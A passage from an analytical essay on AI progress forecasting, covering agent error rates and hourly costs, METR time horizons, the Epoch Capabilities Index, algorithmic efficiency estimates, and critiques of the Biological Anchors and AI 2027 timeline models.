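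The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. But an agent that writes faulty code can run it, see the error message and try again. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of a lasting mistake drops from 5% to 0.5% per step. It would then complete 100 steps about 61% of the time, although it makes just as many mistakes as before. If some fixed share of mistakes always goes unnoticed, the chance of success still falls exponentially as tasks get longer. At 1,000 steps, the same agent would succeed less than 1% of the time.

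K3's test results are compatible with this. It passes 88% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work through a computer's command line, and 42% in SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects. The two tests probably differ in more than length, so we can't attribute the whole gap to compounding errors.

Barak expected that training a large model by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*) might take an unfeasible number of interactions. He suggested training a smaller "verifier" model to choose among the large model's proposals. Developers found ways to run enough interactions. Moonshot trained K3 in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where an agent can act and see what happens. Verifiers became important too, but largely during training. In the K2 Team's version, a verifier scores the outcome of each attempt, and the training process makes successful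 behaviour more likely.

### What does an AI worker cost per hour in 2026?

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, has the same number of parameters as its predecessor, K3. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and a speed of 77 output tokens per second. At that speed, the model would write about 277,000 tokens an hour.

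An agent also has to read. Epoch's estimate of agents' costs used a ratio of 25 tokens read for each one written, and at that ratio the agent would read about 6.9 million tokens an hour. The provider has already processed and stored much of that text, and Moonshot charges 90% less for it.

| What one pays for | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of non-stop writing | 277,000 written | $2.80 |
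| The same, plus reading at the discounted price | 6.9 million more read | $4.20 |
| The same, plus reading at the full price | 6.9 million more read | $16.60 |
| Work that takes a person an hour, at GPT-5's rate of token use | 100,000 to 1 million, priced as output | $1–10 |

Barak's formula gives $28 to $280 an hour at X = 2.8, which is more than ten times too high. But two of the estimates behind it were good. He guessed that simulating a worker would take 100,000 to a million tokens an hour, and 277,000 is well inside that range. And if we use K3's active parameters, so that X = 0.104, his estimate of 10,000/X runs per dollar comes to about 96,000, close to the 100,000 output tokens that a dollar actually buys.

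Such close agreement must be partly luck. Chips have become cheaper since 2022, which lowers the price, but the price also includes a profit margin and the cost of keeping all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory. Still, the worst error in his running costs came from using the same X for both size and computation.

Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the same token prices as K3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus 5.5, which scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis' index, costs twice as much per token.

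The cost of difficult work is harder to estimate, because spending more on an agent brings diminishing returns. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 for each hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. But GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and the older o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability.

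Ord himself suspected that the OpenAI figures were several times too high, because METR had approximated them with the prices of an older, more expensive model. Dividing the budgets in the chart by the length of a shorter, typical task also overstates the usual cost of an hour, because those budgets are ceilings that have to cover the longest tasks. I would therefore put more weight on the pattern than on the dollar amounts.

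METR later measured the point at which AI agents stop being worth the money. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR asked six models to speed up AI research code that people had already optimised heavily. Human researchers needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Agents were cheaper only up to a total spend of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, so a single hourly rate can't describe how their cost compares with a human's.

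The price of tokens also excludes the cost of checking the output. Suppose each attempt costs $10 in tokens and $30 in a reviewer's time, and half the attempts succeed. If retries are independent, each accepted result costs ($10 + $30) / 0.5, or $80, on average, and three quarters of that pays for the reviewer.

Even so, these costs are far below Barak's limit of $1,000 an hour. If running cost were the obstacle to deploying a working system widely, as his calculation assumed, AI would already be doing most remote work. Quality has turned out to be a much greater obstacle. The best system in the July 2026 round of the Remote Labor Index still failed more than four fifths of the freelance projects.

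### Was scale the right thing to count?

Another structural problem is that Barak tied a model's ability to its size. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro without repeating K3's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company put more computation into the reinforcement learning that follows, and the model's score on Artificial Analysis' index rose from about 44 to 55 with no change in X. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that performs on a par with V4-Pro's but activates 8 or 16 billion parameters, depending on the mode, where V4-Pro's activates 49 billion. The developers attribute this partly to better training data.

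The reader who had questioned the Chinchilla rule anticipated some of this. He argued that AGI required no exact scale, because developers could use a smaller model with more computation per answer. Barak replied that smaller models might be enough for restricted areas like coding, but that open-ended tasks needed large ones. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have since provided evidence for both views. In DeepSeek-AI's tests, the small version of V4 did about as well as the large one on reasoning problems when it could reason for longer, but it still did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

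Barak concluded that generally useful AI was probably achievable but would take "more than sheer scale". Developers have used more than scale, including sparse models, new forms of attention and reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether they had to, because nobody is known to have trained a dense model with X = 10. On Barak's scaling, that would take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run in Epoch's data, Grok 4, used about a sixth of that, enough for a dense model of roughly 4 trillion parameters. Developers found cheaper ways to improve their models before reaching X = 10, so his estimate that X must be at least 10 to 100 remains untested.

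## Can AI capability be measured on a single scale?

Barak used the number of parameters as a stand-in for ability, but parameter count became a weaker guide as developers found other ways to improve their models. Most researchers now try to infer ability from test results. A single test isn't useful for long, because models soon get nearly everything right, and it can't be used to compare models that took different tests. Two scales are designed to avoid these problems. METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one number.

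### Time horizons

METR first measures how long people take to complete software tasks. Each task is self-contained, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and comes with a program that scores the result. Typically about four engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

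Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The time the model takes doesn't count, only whether it succeeds. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. A more able model has a higher *α*, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂(*t*) = *α*/*β*. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 80%.

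Barak's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) gives GPT-5's time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve and give a *β* of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a bit under half. GPT-5 would have about a 90% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

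The curve doesn't always fit well. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The change raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. It also made recent progress look faster:

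| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The estimates for individual models are much less precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 gives 320 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

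The intervals widened further as models improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the best models could do nearly every task in the collection. If a model hardly ever fails, the data can't show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%.

METR added its last point to this version of the graph, for Claude Mythos, in May 2026. That November, it published a new version with much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models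 were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work might take a person as long as a programming task, so a model's time horizon depends on the kind of work.

### One number from many tests

The ECI doesn't require timing anyone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

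score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how similar in difficulty the benchmark's questions are. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 1, they would score 40% and 66%. If the slope were 5, they would score 12% and 96%.

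A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlap between the tests that models took makes up for the missing scores. If one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, their results on B link all three tests on one scale.

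The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, whereas Epoch's public index uses a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

One number summarises benchmark results surprisingly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for about 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions tend to reflect what each company concentrates on. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

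But a scale that predicts benchmark scores may not predict useful work. In Hong's test, six models fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on the ECI.

### Steady progress or exponential progress?

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. The two are closely related (the correlation has an R² of 0.85), and the best fit is:

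time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

To see how much the choice of scale matters, suppose a developer starts with a model at GPT-4's level and adds exactly 0.55 units every year. The last column shows what its models would score on an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 5.

| Year | Capability, on Ho and colleagues' scale | Time horizon | Score on the imaginary benchmark |
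|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 12% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 68% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 97% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 99.8% |

The same four models show steady progress in the second column, accelerating progress in the third, and almost none by the end of the fourth. In the third column, the gain grew from 25 minutes in the first year to about 24 hours in the last.

Critics argued in 2026 that questions like "Is AI progress exponential?" can't be answered as they stand because capability has no natural scale. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, and physicists can explain why. Nobody has a comparable theory of what one unit of AI capability would be, so a graph can show which model is better but not by how much.

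Taking minutes literally as a unit of capability leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the time horizon from about five hours to about twelve. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The usual remedy is to plot the logarithm, so that every doubling counts equally. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's own data to test whether doublings are equal. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve as tasks get longer, instead of assuming that each doubling adds the same amount of difficulty. Their model was better than METR's at predicting results that had been left out of the fitting. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

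The even spacing of the ECI also depends on the assumed curve, σ. Under σ, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with slope 1 counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. A somewhat different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

The curve of time horizons shows that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete is growing exponentially, which doesn't prove that AI in general is "improving exponentially." The growth is still a real finding. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates the horizons, so nothing in the method forces them to double at regular intervals.

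### What a change of scale leaves alone

Some conclusions, such as that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Time lags don't depend on the scale either, because a company whose best model today matches what the leader had four months ago is four months behind in any units. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

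Answers to questions about feedback can also stay the same when the capability scale changes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI that helps with AI research could make progress speed itself up. Part of their condition for this is the product of two responses: the percentage rise in capability when algorithms get 1% more efficient, and the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises 1%. Squaring the capability measure doubles the first response and halves the second, so the product stays the same.

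Barak gave a different reason for trusting the graph of time horizons, arguing that its slope is better known than its level. Many of the usual complaints are about the level. For example, requiring 80% reliability cuts GPT-5's horizon to about a fifth, but the doubling time stays about the same. Barak also thinks models pay a "messiness tax" on real work, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to judge. If the tax divides every horizon by ten, and horizons double every six months as he assumes, real work lags behind the tests by about 20 months but improves at the same rate. He admits that it is an open question whether messiness also affects the slope.

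*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports him on one source of error, the human times. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had stronger engineers do the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the graph shows.

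The slope is sensitive to other choices, though. METR's new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, and the choice of starting year matters even more. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 2.3× error in the level equals about five months of progress. But the difference between doubling every 131 days and every 196 days grows to a factor of nearly seven after three years. For forecasts several years ahead, the slope is therefore a bigger source of uncertainty than the level, even if it is measured better.

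### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. If the time horizon were measured in plain minutes instead of on a logarithmic scale, even a constant doubling time would count as acceleration.

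Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning no acceleration. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other six were a line with at most one break, a line that steepens very gradually, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test.

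Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the two separate lines predicted best. They showed a jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend roughly two to three times as steep afterwards. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch couldn't say exactly how fast progress had become. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because recent training hasn't focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

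A smooth change of scale can bend a line but can't create a sudden break, so a real break would be fairly good evidence that the acceleration isn't a product of the scales. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't explain the acceleration. Older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o fall within that stretch, while reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 are above it, where each doubling is harder. Correcting for this difference in difficulty would, if anything, make the acceleration larger.

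The possibility that the tests changed along with the models is harder to rule out. If benchmark designers wrote more tests of mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning just as reasoning models arrived, an index containing those tests would show rapid gains even if other abilities improved no faster than before. The ECI and the mathematics index also share some benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch warns that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error.

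Ho and colleagues had earlier found a break in the capability scores in April 2024, when annual progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. That was several months before the rise of reasoning models, which makes it less likely that they caused the break. The method also produces many false positives. On simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Algorithmic efficiency as what is left over

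In principle, measuring algorithmic efficiency doesn't require a natural scale of capability, only a comparison of how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same performance. But outsiders can't retrain frontier models with old methods, so they estimate efficiency as a *residual*, the part of the improvement that additional compute doesn't explain.

Ho and colleagues did this with a simple equation:

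*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The number *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* stands for everything else. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share the same training methods. The average *k* across the three families was 0.168. If training compute grows fivefold in a year, as Epoch estimates, that adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units of capability. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so growth in compute doesn't account for roughly half of the gain.

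Their own estimate of the leftover part is 0.297 units a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year, so they conclude that algorithmic efficiency grows about 6× a year. This result is very sensitive to *k* because *k* is in an exponent. It would be 4× with the *k* of Llama 2 (0.20) and about 20× with that of Llama 3.1 (0.12). With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. The leftover part also includes anything else that raises scores, such as better data and longer reasoning before each answer.

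Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3× a year for pre-training alone and either 3.5× or 10× a year for the whole process of making a model. After three years, 3.5× a year compounds to 43× and 10× a year to 1,000×.

There may be no single correct figure, because some methods help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training became about 1.5× more efficient per year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. The equation above assumes these rates are equal.

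*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A mixture-of-experts design might save only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Someone who measures the design's benefit after years of growth in compute will credit the algorithm with a gain that partly depended on bigger training runs. This matters for predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI would keep improving AI with roughly the same chips.

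Davidson agrees that scale-dependence inflates the estimates but thinks the effect is small. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. A fair comparison would hold compute constant, with the company using its 2026 methods to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

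Davidson argues that companies probably make such comparisons every few months, and that shorter intervals reduce the bias. At 3× growth a year, compute rises by only about a third in three months, so new methods gain little from the extra scale. He is guessing about what companies do privately, and he asks them to publish the figures that would test this. His argument is also a weaker defense of public estimates that combine models from several years and very different scales.

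Davidson raised another difficulty two weeks earlier in *Updates from METR report* (2026), and shorter intervals don't remove it. Researchers may discover some algorithms only because they are working at a new scale. With compute held fixed, they might never find those algorithms, however carefully a company had measured the earlier gains. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR foresaw no bottlenecks, which Davidson counts as evidence against this possibility.

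## How do models turn compute and trends into a date, and how have they done?

The simplest way to forecast a date is to pick a quantity that is growing, decide what level of it would mean that general AI had arrived, and work out how long the growth will take:

years = log(required level / present level) / log(annual growth factor)

In December 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1× a year. The forecasting group AI Futures Project extended that trend in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and projected that revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate general AI, and a threshold of $10 trillion would make the date about a year and a half earlier. More elaborate models differ mainly in how they choose the required level and whether they let the growth rate change over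 time.

### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a "transformative model" and when a developer could afford to do so. Many copies of such a model would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the post announcing her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

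Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Her bridging assumption was that the computation behind a brain is informative about the computation needed to train a machine with similar abilities. There are several ways to count the computation behind a brain, and she gave each a weight. Epoch AI lists them in a 2022 guide to the report:

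| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
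| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that all these estimates are far too low.

The evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm, with about 10²¹ of them alive at any time. For the neural network anchors, Cotra started with the computation a brain does per second and worked out how many parameters a network with that much processing power would typically have. She then estimated how many examples it takes to train that many parameters, and how long each example lasts. She called the length of each example the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, the horizon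 may be as short as the sentence. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, and each thousandfold increase in it raises the median requirement about 300-fold.

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. To find out when someone could afford the training run, Cotra projected three trends:

- **Algorithms.** The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years.
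- **Hardware.** The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling a millionfold.
- **Spending.** After a rapid rise up to 2025, the largest training budget doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

A short calculation roughly reproduces Cotra's result. If algorithms also improve twofold every 2.5 years, the three trends multiply to 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41, or about 2.5× a year. GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴. Growth of 2.5× a year closes that gap in about 29 years, around 2049. Her full model, which combines all the anchors, put the chance of transformative AI at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

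### Does the brain tell us anything about the compute needed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Cotra's bridging assumption carried no information. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects general AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. We know much less about how brains use computation, and nothing about how the first general AI will use it. Yudkowsky argued that this ignorance is no reason to expect the two amounts of computation to be similar, and that using several anchors with wide error ranges doesn't help if the comparison itself is wrong.

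He also argued that an estimate of the hardware AI requires will predictably be too high if it is based on today's best-known method, because people keep learning how to build AI with less. Cotra's model did allow for algorithms improving, but he doubted that her rate of improvement could explain the past. At that rate, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. He clearly thought this was absurd, since those methods came from the very beginning of deep learning.

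Yudkowsky also objected that Cotra's date of 2050 fit a half-joking rule, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's processing speed to predict strong AI for 2010, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra was repeating Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He read its date as a soft upper limit, because if training an enormous network would work, then by the time someone can afford to do it, someone will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. A new method would make the date earlier without making the calculation worthless. Their real disagreement was about whether the enormous network would work. Yudkowsky, who had anticipated this reply, thought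 it probably wouldn't work at all, and suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design probably would work, given decades of further innovation.

He was also less impressed by Platt's rule. His own median was about 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years. He thought Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive next to the common view that nothing of the kind would ever happen.

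If the date is treated as an upper limit, however, the forecast can hardly be proved wrong before that date. Transformative AI could arrive in 2030 or 2040 and still be consistent with an upper limit of 2050. Cotra's report made a stronger claim. She thought that routes that need less compute might make her dates too late and that other obstacles might make them too early, so on balance she offered the result as a rough central estimate, which could be shown to be wrong by 2026.

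### The parameter that failed

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thought a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible, since most current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But he found that most of the model had held up. Companies had built the enormous data centres it implied, and Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of computation. She had left out the growing length of training runs, but that omission made a smaller difference.

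Her big error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%, or threefold, according to Epoch AI's data. Combined with 3.6× annual growth in physical compute, that made effective compute grow 10.7× a year.

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the 2012 model, to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two or three years because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to improve on. According to Alexander, later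 research found that efficiency instead improves faster on difficult tasks, because researchers have already made the obvious improvements on easy ones.

The calculation above can show how much this one number matters. The table still uses GPT-3 as the starting point and the medium-horizon anchor as the goal.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Year the goal is reached |
|---|---|---|
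| Cotra's three trends | 2.5× | 2049 |
| The same, but with the 16-month halving time left unadjusted | 3.1× | 2043 |
| The same, but with efficiency tripling every year | 5.6× | 2035 |
| Epoch AI's figures for all the trends | 10.7× | 2031 |

So Cotra's adjustment alone made the date about six years later, and the choice of an easy task added about eight more.

Alexander says earlier forecasters expected growth of 3.6× a year, rather than 2.5×. His figure covers both Cotra and Tom Davidson. In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up AI research, and got a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, and the date moved to 2030.

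The choice of anchor mattered less than critics had expected. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. He also says the differences between horizon lengths barely matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. This last claim seems overstated, because the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, which at Cotra's growth rate amounts to about 13 years, nearly as much as the error in algorithms. Still, being wrong by a factor of 100,000 about the requirement throws the forecast off no more than being wrong by a factor of 2.3 about annual growth.

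The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model seemed complicated but could depend on one or two parameters, one of which Cotra had based on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for price and efficiency trends instead of ranges. The fixed values help explain why it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that are now typical forecasts.

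Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He was right about the direction of the error, and his Go example challenged the number that turned out to be wrong. But he also named mixture-of-experts models as a technique that might make training cheaper, and said he didn't expect it to succeed. Kimi K3 and many other leading models now use it. Alexander thinks the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened, and that reasoning models were too small a change to count. Others could reasonably disagree, since nobody agreed in advance on what would count as a new paradigm.

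There are two reasons not to conclude that the repaired model works. First, the threefold figure is itself a residual, and Ho and colleagues' very uncertain estimate was sixfold, which would make the year in the last row of the table 2029. Second, transformative AI hasn't arrived, so when Alexander says that the corrected date of 2030 fits the current mood, he is comparing it only with other forecasts.

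### The AI 2027 model

By 2025 forecasters could set the required level by extending METR's measurements of time horizons instead of comparing AI with the brain.

The AI Futures Project turned a trend into a date for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. It forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, while a colleague chose a month and a half. The model added a few months for the system to become cheap, then shortened the total because AI would speed up the research along the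 way.

The forecasters gave about equal weight to two shapes of growth. With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In the *superexponential* version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10*T*. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 39 months, twenty take 53, and fifty take just under 60. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into five years, at which point the time horizon would be infinite.

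The two shapes give very different results with the model's own starting values. This table uses 2,000 working hours per year and leaves out the adjustments for cost and faster research.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 3.75 years |

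The forecasters' disagreement about the required horizon shifts the date by more than two years in the exponential column, but by only about eight months in the superexponential column. Most of the effect that their choice of threshold seemed to have on the date therefore depends on the assumed shape of the trend.

### titotal's critique and the reply

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code in June 2025 and pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the superexponential curve makes the starting point almost irrelevant too. Even if AI started with a time horizon of one nanosecond and needed a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. For dates after the curve reaches infinity, the formula returns complex numbers. titotal accepted that such a curve might serve as an approximation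 over a short period, but wanted strong evidence for using it.

He thought the evidence was weak. The write-up gave no reason for the 10% figure, and every simulation used exactly that value, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The starting horizon was also fixed, at 15 minutes.

The forecasters argued that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk, which would make growth more superexponential. titotal replied that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, so correcting for it should slow the trend. Lifland agreed to drop that argument. The forecasters also suggested that going from week-long tasks to year-long tasks might be only half as hard as going from an hour to a week, because it requires fewer new skills. titotal doubted this for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples and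 tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. A third argument was that horizons had recently been doubling faster, but that could equally be a one-time gain from new training methods or a switch to a faster exponential.

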